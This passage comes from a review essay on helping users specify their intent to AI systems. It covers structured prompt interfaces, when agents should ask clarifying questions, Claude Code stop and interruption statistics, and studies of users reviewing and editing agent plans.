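People added slightly fewer wishes with the cards than in chat, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The tool may have made some additions unnecessary by listing requirements that people would otherwise have typed. But the experiment can't show how many of those requirements participants cared about.

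The large drop in corrections is more encouraging, although some of it may come from the labelling. The software automatically counted slider movements as adjustments, so moving the length slider because the text was too long counted as an adjustment, while typing the same complaint into the chat probably counted as a correction. The drop in returns to earlier versions doesn't depend on these labels. In chat, people often went back because the system had ignored something they had already said. One complained that the system had changed the whole text when asked to change a specific part. Keeping each wish as a separate, lasting item probably reduces this problem.

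IntentFlow also helps users check the result. Pointing at a card highlights the passages that reflect it, and participants often did this between changes. On 11 occasions they went from adjusting one wish to adding another, often after such a check, which suggests that inspecting the text can help users notice a missing requirement. Kim and colleagues reviewed 46 earlier papers and found that 14 described ways to break a vague request into parts, but only six showed users how the output reflected their wishes.

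However, highlighting can only help with wishes that have a card, so it can't help with an allergy nobody has mentioned. The experiment also contained no planted errors, so it didn't test whether highlighting helps people notice mistakes.

### More thought before the first draft

The benefit people describe most clearly is that controls make them think. Park and colleagues compared their tool with a chat interface that could expand short prompts, using the same AI model to generate the screens in both. Designers, software engineers and product managers tried both. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the tool 5.93 and chat 4.64 for expressing their intent, and 6.14 and 3.93 for thinking through the design.

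Participants also felt that the results matched their goals better (5.64 versus 4.86), but this was the smallest difference among the ten measures. They seem to have noticed a big improvement in how the work felt and a smaller one in the results. Even the smaller improvement is only their opinion, and people may rate a new tool generously when its inventors are asking the questions.

In one task, participants had to create a screen from detailed requirements. The researchers could have checked the finished screens against those requirements, but the paper reports no such check. It says differences in the designs themselves still need testing.

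In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues tested an interface that has users do more of their thinking before the first draft. Twelve people each built two small websites, a guide to alien planets and an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures, using an ordinary chat box for one and guided questions for the other. In the guided version, the user first describes the project in one to three sentences. The system then generates multiple-choice questions in five fixed categories: where and when people will use the site, its tone, the main things visitors will do, what should stand out, and what to avoid. Every question also has a text box for anything the options don't cover. The software then turns the answers into a prompt.

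Ten of the 12 participants said the questions made them think more critically about what the website should include. One described the method as good at "forcing me to understand what my product would look like". Participants also typed about 24 fewer words when they revised their requests. The paper's summary describes this as fewer iterations, but the reported measure is word count.

The guided version took almost 16 minutes longer on average and saved only 24 words. People's ratings of how well the final site reflected their intentions differed between the two versions by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Even so, eight of the 12 people preferred the guided version.

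Agarwal and colleagues think people revised less because their first prompts were better. That is plausible, but participants who had just answered a long series of questions may also have been less willing to keep revising. If the first prompts were better, chat users may have caught up by fixing a draft once they saw it. That approach works well for a website about imaginary animals, but less well for a restaurant booking with a nonrefundable deposit.

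### A checklist that the researchers filled in

*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) seems to show that a checklist produces much better answers. It compared short "raw" prompts with versions rewritten using a checklist, and with prompts that told the model to ask clarifying questions first. The checklist covered the model's role or rules, the context of the request, and the format of the answer. Three people each ran the prompts on a different model (ChatGPT, Claude or Grok) and scored the answers on an eight-point scale for completing the task, correctness, following the stated requirements, and clarity.

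The checklist versions scored 7.50 on average, the clarifying-question versions 6.67 and the raw prompts 5.67. The checklist versions also led to shorter exchanges than the raw prompts, mostly because they specified more precisely what the answer should look like.

This result is much less impressive once you read the prompts. The raw travel prompt was "Plan a vacation in Europe". The checklist version asked for a seven-day trip for two adults on about $2,500, excluding international flights, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. The raw coding prompt was "Generate code for user input". The checklist version asked for a program that checks whether a piece of text is a palindrome (the same backwards as forwards), which no model could have guessed from the raw prompt. The checklist appeared to help most with coding, raising the average score from 4.67 to 7.83.

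The researchers wrote both versions, so the extra details came from them. The comparison supports Wen and colleagues' finding that fuller requests get more useful answers, but it doesn't show that a checklist would get those details out of a user. The checklist has no heading for budget or diet, so a real traveller might have filled it in with "you are a travel agent", "this is for my holiday" and "use bullet points", and still forgotten to mention being vegetarian.

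The scoring was also open to bias, as Ghosh acknowledges, because the study had no independent raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer.

### Nobody had the full list

Most of these studies measured how people felt (ratings of control, clarity and satisfaction) or how they worked (time, words typed and corrections). Neither kind of measure shows how much of the user's intent reached the AI.

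Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring completeness in a check of their tool, IntentFlow, before the main experiment. They chose 12 prompts, ran them through the tool, and had 60 people recruited online judge the results, five for each prompt. The evaluators agreed in 95% of their answers that the list of requirements was reasonably complete, and in 94% that the tool had linked the requirements to the right passages.

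But the evaluators hadn't written the prompts. They could judge whether a list covered what a request of that kind would normally need, but they couldn't know what a particular writer had left out. Some also had trouble with the controls. When a slider called "Formality Level" started at 4, it was hard to tell how formal 4 was. (The tool itself has explanations for such settings, but the evaluators didn't see them.)

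In the experiments by Kim, Park and Agarwal, the participants judged whether the result matched their intent. They are the right people to say whether they like a result, but they can't mark it down for missing something they have forgotten. A user who didn't think of the nut allergy when booking may not think of it when filling in the questionnaire either, and could give the restaurant full marks.

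A better test would record what people want before they see any interface. Participants could list everything that matters to them about a real task, then make the request a few days later with either a chat box or a form. Researchers could count how many of the listed items reached the AI. They could also ask participants whether they really wanted each extra item in the request or the form had suggested it.

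### The case against forms

A form can only cover what its designer foresaw. One of Agarwal's participants felt that the possibilities for the website were "framed by the questions", and three said they would have preferred more open-ended input. Controls generated by a model have a similar limit, because the model will probably suggest what most people care about. That may help users mention common concerns such as a guest's allergies, but not a guest's refusal to eat at a restaurant owned by an ex-husband.

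Categories can also distort what people do say. Some of Park's participants at first confused "Design Style" with "Visual Mood", though they could usually tell them apart after one or two attempts. Some also noticed that long descriptions "thinned out" when the tool divided them among its fields. A user could see that every field was filled in and not notice that the most important part of a sentence was missing.

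Suggested settings can create the opposite problem by adding preferences the user never had. Five of the 20 people in Xu's first study regularly deleted some of a template's default properties because they were too general or didn't fit the task. Other users may leave unwanted settings in place and get a result shaped by preferences that aren't theirs. One of Park's participants said, "I could just accept good suggestions and move on". The suggestions may have expressed exactly what the participant wanted, or accepting them may only have been the quickest way to continue.

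In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had chosen between ready-made preferences accepted more recommendations that broke a hard constraint, which suggests they noticed fewer errors. Menus and preselected settings involve much the same kind of choice, so they might have a similar effect, but none of the studies of controls tested this.

Forms also take effort. Besides the extra 16 minutes, four of Agarwal's participants complained that the guided questions were repetitive. People who tried OOPrompt mentioned delays while the system processed their properties. They also missed the continuous back-and-forth of chat. For a small request, filling in the controls can take longer than fixing a bad answer.

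Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the task. In a second study by Xu and colleagues, eight of the earlier participants did three kinds of work, first with ordinary prompting and then with OOPrompt. Seven of the eight preferred OOPrompt for planning a retreat in Denver for 50 people, and the eighth saw no difference. It was much less useful for arguing one side of a disagreement about money, because people found it hard to break an argument into properties and kept writing long sentences. Participants generally agreed that the tool helped them capture points they might have overlooked. But since they always used ordinary prompting first, some of those points may have come from doing the task a second time.

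Other research on what people prefer fits this pattern. As Xu and colleagues summarise it, *We Need Structured Output* by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that people often prefer graphical controls for precise, low-level constraints, while natural language suits open-ended or nuanced requirements. *Beyond ChatBots* (2023) similarly assigns language to abstract goals and graphics to organised exploration. For the dinner, controls would suit the price limit and the single table, while "somewhere old friends can talk for hours" is better as a sentence. However, people might still forget a constraint when using the format they prefer.

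The most promising design probably combines free text with editable fields and fixed controls. Several of Xu's participants wanted to start with a rough request in their own words and sort out the details afterwards. Park and colleagues recommend turning such a request into editable fields while keeping the original text in view, so that users can see what the fields leave out. A few fixed controls could cover the hard constraints that matter most for the task, and the user could ignore the rest.

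One of those controls should probably be for things to avoid. Several people in Xu's first study asked for a way to exclude things, and one said that "users may not know what they want, but know what they don't". On the restaurant form, a box labelled "anything to avoid?" would let the user mention nuts even if the designer hadn't thought of allergies. It would also let the user rule out the ex-husband's restaurant.

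## When should an AI ask a clarifying question, and what do the answers add?

A form has the same questions for everyone, but an AI system can choose a question to suit the request or ask none. A good question can reveal a constraint the user forgot to mention. But every question takes time, and few people will tolerate ten questions when booking a table.

### Weighing a question against a guess

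An AI should ask a clarifying question when guessing would, on average, cause the user more trouble than answering would. Suppose an agent is about to send out dinner invitations and isn't sure which Friday the user means. Its guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would mean the user spends 20 minutes sending corrections. Answering a question would take one minute. Guessing would take up six minutes of the user's time on average (30% of 20), so asking saves five. The break-even point is a 5% chance of error, because 5% of 20 minutes is one minute. Below that, the agent should go ahead without asking.

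This assumes that the answer will prevent the mistake. If the question had only an even chance of doing so, perhaps because it was poorly worded, asking would save just two minutes and the break-even point would rise to 10%. An interruption can also take up much more than the minute spent typing. If it breaks the user's concentration and wastes ten minutes in all, the agent should guess. The 20-minute estimate also applies only if somebody catches the mistake; otherwise, the guests will turn up on the wrong night.

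Whether an AI should ask a question depends on the stakes as much as on its uncertainty. Perhaps only one dinner in 50 includes a guest with a nut allergy, but a mistake could be so harmful that an AI planning the meal should ask every time. It can probably keep guessing about background music, even if it is wrong half the time, because a wrong guess does little harm.

### From an email assistant to language models

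In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of information. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied similar reasoning to software in 1999. Its example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking.

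Horvitz analyzed the choice between acting and doing nothing by comparing four outcomes, in which the system acts or doesn't and the user wanted the action or didn't. Acting is better when the probability that the user wants it is above L / (L + B), where B is the benefit of acting when the user wants it and L is the loss from acting when they don't. If opening the calendar saves 30 seconds when the user wants it and wastes 10 seconds when they don't, the threshold is 10 / 40, or 25%. If the system also emails everyone involved, and a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, the threshold rises to about 95%.

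When LookOut couldn't find a definite time in an email, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user choose. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is uncertain. An agent that doesn't know the budget for dinner could similarly suggest three restaurants at different prices and leave the booking to the user.

Language models made it much easier for software to ask questions in ordinary words, and researchers began by simply prompting the models to ask, as in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Li, Tamkin and colleagues. In Ghosh's comparison, this produced better answers than short prompts alone, but it gives the model no explicit rule for deciding when a question is worthwhile.

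In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model calculates whether a question is worth asking. It gives a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it goes through the possible answers, revises the probabilities given each one, and works out how much better its best action would be. The question's value is the average improvement, weighted by how likely each answer is. The model subtracts a fixed penalty for bothering the user. If the best question's value is still above zero, the model asks it, and otherwise it acts.

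A question can be informative and still have no value by this measure. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive might settle the choice.

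Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reached a set level of confidence, like 90%. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A confidence threshold could do about as well, but the right threshold changed with the task and the penalty for each question. One reason is that confidence doesn't reflect the stakes. In these tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so it made sense to ask more questions about a patient.

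The calculation is only as good as the model's probabilities, which were less accurate for diagnosis than for animals. When the penalty for asking questions was highest, one model scored −0.96 with the method and would have scored 0 by never asking anything. Dong and colleagues also chose the penalty and kept it the same for every question, though a real user would probably find the tenth question more annoying than the first.

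### Agents seldom ask about missing constraints

The rule works only if the agent suspects that something is missing. In the AM-Bench experiment, Huang and colleagues recorded each time an agent asked for information or permission. Nobody replied, so they estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the average result for the same task, model and harness with complete instructions.

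When the goal was unclear, these imagined answers raised the rate of completed tasks by 15.4 percentage points. When the context was unclear, such as which data source to use, the gain was 8.0 points. When the constraints were unclear, completion rose by only 1.2 points, which isn't surprising, since agents were already finishing most of those tasks. More worryingly, compliance with the constraints rose by only 4.5 points, to 30.1%, compared with 98.7% when the instructions were complete.

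The gain from asking about constraints was small because the agents rarely asked, not because the answers were worth little. When the instructions left out the constraints, compliance could have risen by 94 points but rose by 4.7, which implies that agents asked in roughly one run in 20. By similar arithmetic, they asked in about a third of runs when the goal was missing. An agent can hardly overlook a missing goal, but it has no reason to ask about a rule when nothing indicates that one is missing.

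These estimates probably overstate the benefit of the questions that agents did ask. They assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then performs as well as if it had known it from the start. Laban and colleagues found that models do considerably worse when the same information arrives over several messages.

The harness, meaning the software around the model, made a large difference to how often agents asked questions. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. NullClaw's average success rate was 2.3 points behind that of Codex, another harness, but 6.4 points ahead with the imagined answers. How often an agent asks therefore depends partly on product design, which developers can change without waiting for a better model.

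Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may access, because the agent probably won't ask. They also advise developers to let agents raise an unresolved point before any action that depends on it. A product could also ask a fixed question before risky work, such as "Is there anything I mustn't change or spend money on?" That would take a few seconds and wouldn't depend on the agent detecting that something is unclear.

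### Questions people can answer

A clarifying question helps only if it asks about the right subject and the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem in *Asking What Matters*, using reports of real software bugs. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports without some of the information, such as the error message or the steps that trigger the bug. On 700 of the shortened reports, a coding agent fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% with the full reports. Information about the error itself seemed to matter most, although the differences between kinds of information were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

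The researchers then had models write questions about the shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the short report but present in the full one. About 37% of GPT-5's questions met both conditions. The answers to the rest were either already in the short report or missing from the full one.

The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could see, copy or do. A user can answer "Which Python version?", but answering "What is the optimal version?" means solving part of the problem. A user can paste in an error message but is unlikely to know what order a program's internal components run in. It also helps to ask for something small, such as a ten-line script that shows the bug, instead of a description of the whole system. A booking agent should ask "What's the most anyone would want to pay?" instead of "What is the optimal price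 point for your group?"

As the agent asked more questions, a smaller share of them were answerable, and its success levelled off. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that useless questions and replies may also distract the agent, which has to read them along with everything else.

They used these findings to train a small model, Clariti, to ask better questions. The training rewarded questions that the bug report hadn't already answered, that were specific to the bug, that the user could answer, and that concerned the most useful kinds of information. The table shows the results on 250 bugs.

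| What the coding agent received | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Short report only | 22.4% | none |
| Answers to GPT-5 Nano's questions | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to Clariti's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report | 41.6% | none |

Clariti did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. For a bug that put stray spaces into PDF files, GPT-5 asked about a detail of the typesetting code that few users would know, while Clariti asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output. For another bug, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and Clariti asked none.

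When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. They take this as evidence that unanswerable questions do harm, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Nano's questions were answerable about as rarely and still raised the success rate to 29.6%.

GPT-5 played the user, answering from the full bug report, and no real users took part. A real person might see an error message that isn't in the report, or might not understand the question. Real people also forget things, get bored and give wrong answers, so asking could help less in practice.

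### Training models to ask

Dong and colleagues add a calculation to an existing model. Another approach is to train the model on the results of its questions, so that it learns which ones help.

CLEAT estimates the value of a clarifying question by running a conversation forward from the same point several times. The agent asks the question in some runs and carries on as it normally would in others, and the difference in average task score is the question's value. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value, and the agent learns from the results of the same runs. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and has the agent ask it only if that value is above zero.

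The comparison avoids crediting a question for a success that would have happened without it. It has to be repeated during training because the value of a question depends on what the agent can do with the answer. An agent gains nothing from asking if it ignores the answer, and it no longer needs to ask once it has learned to guess well. When the researchers stopped updating the controller partway through training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

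CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings its developers tested. On one set of travel tasks, a small model trained with CLEAT succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Guiding the training towards whichever questions revealed the most about the user was less reliable, and in two customer service settings, for airlines and telecoms, it did worse than no guidance.

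CLEAT sometimes answered correctly without asking about everything that was missing. On a test with missing information, its final answers were right 48.4% of the time, although it had resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of cases. The users were again simulated, and the controller could choose only from questions that another component had prepared.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant on simulated users too, but then tested it with real people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a natural request for an image. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. At the end, the assistant wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

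When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered 13.6% with training and 14.8% without. The improvement therefore came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

In the experiment with people, 76 participants tried to get an image generator to reproduce photographs. They wrote a request, answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15, and then got one image. Each person did three photographs with the trained model and three with the untrained one. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished each round about a minute and a half sooner. The questions also brought the image closer to the photograph, by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085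 with the untrained one, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. Both improvements are small, and the researchers didn't measure whether people preferred the resulting images.

The trained model asked fewer questions, but the whole exchange grew from 195 words to 267. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The questions less often called for a plain yes or no, which may have led people to say more at once.

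The experiment also shows how hard it is to specify something completely, even with a clear goal. Participants could look at the photograph the whole time, and their requests had a median length of 74 words, yet their answers to the questions still added useful details. Someone planning a dinner has no picture to look at and may not have decided what they want, so it isn't clear that the results would apply.

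This method seems better at teaching a model what to ask than when to stop. The experiment also didn't test when the model should ask, because it asked a question every turn and the person decided when to stop. In the simulations where the model could decide, it tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 points fewer of the hidden details. Training against simulated users who lost patience didn't give the model a clear advantage with impatient users either.

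### Asking in conversation or through a menu

An AI can ask clarifying questions one at a time in conversation or show them all at once with options to choose from. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for people who query a database in plain English. Their requests are often more ambiguous than they look. "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995" could mean revenue before or after discounts, with or without returned items, and by the customer's nation or the supplier's. Each reading gives a different but plausible table of figures.

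The menu version finds each ambiguous phrase and lists its possible meanings. For a vague term such as "high", it provides a slider. It runs the database query as soon as the user makes a choice, so the user can switch between meanings and see how the figures change. This helps users both specify what they want and check the result, because someone who sees revenue fall sharply when returns are excluded learns that the choice matters.

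With simulated users and the model o4-mini, the menu led to the right result in 42.4% of tasks and conversation in 43.7%. The user's effort scored 18 with the menu and 34 in conversation. Limiting the conversational version to one question reduced effort to 20 but also lowered accuracy to 31.5%. However, Hu and colleagues calculated effort from how much text the simulated user read and wrote, counting reading at a tenth the rate of writing. Choosing an option takes very little writing, so a menu was almost bound to look easier on this measure.

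They also tried both versions with eight people who regularly analyse data. Each person asked three questions with each version and rated the experience from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Conversation | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| Effort | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| Frustration | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Clear how the system had read the question | 5.13 | 5.75 |
| Confidence in the result | 5.25 | 5.38 |

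These results favour the menu, but eight people are too few to say much about differences of less than a point. The study also doesn't report how often the participants got the right answer, so we can't tell whether their confidence was justified.

That matters because the menus were often incomplete. GPT-6 Sol listed every ambiguity and every possible meaning in only 40.8% of tasks. The older GPT-5 did so in 59.2% at its default setting, but its lists always included something unnecessary. A user who is given four choices may reasonably assume there are no others to make. In a conversation, the user can add something the system didn't ask about, and a menu could at least warn that its list may be incomplete.

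People may also check the result less carefully after answering questions, as Zheng and colleagues found with two multiple-choice questions about preferences. If so, the answers have to improve the result enough to offset the mistakes that users no longer catch.

### When Claude Code stops and when users step in

Most of this evidence comes from simulations or small experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what happens in a widely used product, the company's coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic took samples of 500,000 occasions when users interrupted the agent and 500,000 occasions when it finished a turn, meaning a stretch of work between one message from the user and the next. It had its model Claude sort the reasons into groups. These were the most common ones:

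| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
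| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops are to clarify a vague request. It stops much more often to offer a choice between approaches, which can also reveal a preference the user may not have considered until the agent proposed two. Nearly a third of user interruptions supplied context or corrections. Some of these probably answered questions the agent should have asked, though we can't tell how many from the data.

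Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks became harder, but the agent's own stops increased faster. This roughly fits the ask-or-proceed rule, because a complex task can go wrong in more ways and leave more work to redo.

Experience changed how people supervised the agent. Those who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

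Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but then the higher rate of interruptions isn't good evidence that experienced users pay closer attention, because someone who no longer approves each action can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who dislike working with the agent probably give up before their 750th session.

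In data from other companies' agents that run on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so the agent's own decision to stop matters most on complex tasks, where people are least likely to be watching.

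Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before acting, could also affect how often it stops. The study counted stops but didn't judge whether each one was worthwhile, and it couldn't count the times when the agent should have asked but went ahead. The AM-Bench results suggest that many of those cases would involve constraints, so an agent that asks more questions on hard tasks could still fail to ask about a rule the user forgot to mention.

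The figures describe software work from late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that this is no longer the default on most individual and team plans. Users who don't approve each action have fewer occasions to remember a constraint and mention it, so a question from the agent may be their last good chance to do so before the work is finished.

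## Does it help to review an agent's plan or take part in its steps?

A clarifying question settles a point that is already open when the user makes the request, but when an agent works for hours, many important choices come up only later. For example, few people booking a dinner would think to say what the agent should do if the only table for eight is at 9:45. In the long tasks in *JarvisBench* (2026), a test of agents, the instructions include the essential constraints from the start, but decisions that need the user still come up during the work.

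Many agents write a plan before acting and let the user change it. The plan fills in details that the request left open, and once the user approves it, the agent treats those details as instructions. For example, a user who approves "book the highest-rated restaurant" has put ratings ahead of other qualities, such as a quiet room, perhaps without noticing.

### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

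People write differently when they hand over long work to an AI than when they hand it to a person. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution to choose a project that would take months, such as a literature review or planning a home renovation. Each participant spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI. Some wrote the human brief first, and others wrote the AI brief first.

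Participants wrote an average of 346 words when briefing the AI and 175 when briefing a colleague. They gave the colleague a general direction and left the method open, but specified the AI's work more tightly. All 16 told the AI in detail what to produce, half told it where to look for information, and many set rules for when it had to stop and report. One designer wanted a daily update on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next. The participant planning a renovation listed the city departments the AI should consult, but wouldn't have done so for a person: "I hired them because they know where to go."

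Participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and to "steamroll" past anything unclear. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple.

The extra words may not mean that people told the AI more about what they wanted, since many of those words were about controlling how the AI worked. Participants said both briefs felt complete, but that is weak evidence that they were, given 20 minutes of writing about months of work. Some also said people often don't know clearly what they want when a project begins. Nobody carried out the briefs, so the study can't show whether the railway tracks would have prevented any mistakes. The participants were also experienced users of AI agents, and most people would probably write less.

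Petridis and colleagues propose giving users something to react to before the main work starts. An agent writing a literature review could first draft one paragraph or do a trial run with only a few papers. The trial might reveal that the agent can't open an important library, a problem few users would think to mention in a brief.

### From a request to a revised plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Given the dinner request, the agent would first judge whether it is clear and, if not, ask a question, perhaps about which city. It would then write a short list of steps in plain English, which might be to find restaurants with space for eight at 7:30 on Friday, choose the one with the best reviews, and book it. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the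 chat, for example by adding "one table, at most $50 a head" to the first step. The agent updates the plan and shows it again after each change, until the user accepts it.

The agent then starts work, and the user can watch, pause it or take over the browser. The agent keeps checking whether the plan still makes sense. Suppose no restaurant has a single table for eight at 7:30. The agent returns to planning and proposes 9 o'clock, which the user also has to approve. The user may reply that two tables side by side at 7:30 would be better. The choice between a later time and separate tables wasn't in the request or the first plan, and the user may not have known which they preferred until the problem came up.

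The user can also correct the agent's method. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plans to buy a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The request was clear, and the user could see the problem only by reading the plan.

### People like being able to steer

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with simulated users on 162 general research questions. The agent answered 30.3% of them correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user. The simulated user had a human-written guide to each task, which real users seldom have. Not all of the gain came from planning, because the simulated user could also help during the work and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none.

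The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. Participants often edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences. Most also changed it while the agent was working, but the agent sometimes failed to adapt. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website but chose not to step in, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

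Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) combined planning and work more closely in *Cocoa*. After interviewing nine doctoral students about how they plan research, they built an agent that puts an editable plan inside the user's document. The user can run one step, correct its result, and then change the steps that follow. They can also assign steps to themselves, so a researcher might let the agent search for papers but choose the most important ones personally.

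Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both with the same underlying agent, to work on questions from their own projects. They edited about a third of the plan's steps. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat. The two didn't differ significantly in ease of use or in the usefulness of their results.

Seven of the lab participants then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially deep reading and decisions about the main idea. Several also changed direction after seeing early results. People often learn what they want by looking at partial work, and they can't revise the plan to reflect that if they can edit it only at the start.

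Neither project counted the errors that people missed, a question that *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) takes up separately.

### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people helps them judge when to trust an agent. The analysis covers 248 people, recruited online and split into four groups. Two groups could edit the agent's plan and two couldn't. Within each pair, one group checked and corrected every action as the agent worked, and the other let it run. Everyone did the same six tasks in a simulation. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, and only three of the six original plans got a 5.

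Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. counted trust as well placed if the person trusted a plan that had full marks or distrusted one that didn't. All four groups scored about 50%. Half of the original plans were flawed, so trusting every plan would also have scored about 50%, and most people trusted nearly all of them. For the tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of each group judged the plan correctly.

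This measure has a weakness, because a plan's rating was a poor guide to the agent's results. The plan for paying a credit card bill was rated as flawed, but the agent produced a correct result 78% of the time with no human help. The plan for a trip to Japan got full marks, but without help the agent usually picked an unsuitable itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time. People who trusted the credit card plan were arguably right. However, the researchers also compared trust with the actual results, leaving out plans that editing had made worse. By that measure, trust was well placed 64% to 66% of the time in every group, so taking part still made no difference.

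Editing didn't reliably improve the plans either:

| Task | Original plan | After editing (average in each group) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

The currency task shows how editing the plan could help. The agent could perform only one action per step, but the plan put two transactions in one step. Without editing, the agent never succeeded, even when people checked every action, because nobody could change the plan once work had begun. Editing raised the success rate to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, where the plan was correct from the start, editing lowered the success rate from around 90% to around 80%.

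Checking actions as they happened helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised success from 3–6% to 22–23% because people could reject the wrong itinerary. Most people still didn't notice that the itinerary was wrong.

People who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and felt less confident in the plans. Their lower confidence wasn't useful, because they didn't get better at telling flawed plans from good ones.

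### Why the results differ

The people who tried Magentic-UI and Cocoa mostly edited plans to suit their own preferences or research, which they knew better than anyone else. Participants in He's study had to predict whether an agent would correctly carry out a request that someone else had written. People can tell that they would prefer Thai food to Italian without knowing how the agent works, but they need some knowledge of the agent to see that a step contains too many actions.

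It also matters when users review the plan. Cocoa's users saw real results before they revised theirs, while participants in He's study had to judge the plan from the text alone. Those plans were neatly organised and covered most of the request, so they looked right even when they were wrong. One participant mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

The study by He used GPT-3.5, a much older model, and the rule of one action per step was specific to that system. Current agents would probably make fewer of those mistakes. But a better-written plan can still contain a wrong assumption about what the user wants, and the better writing may make that assumption harder to spot.

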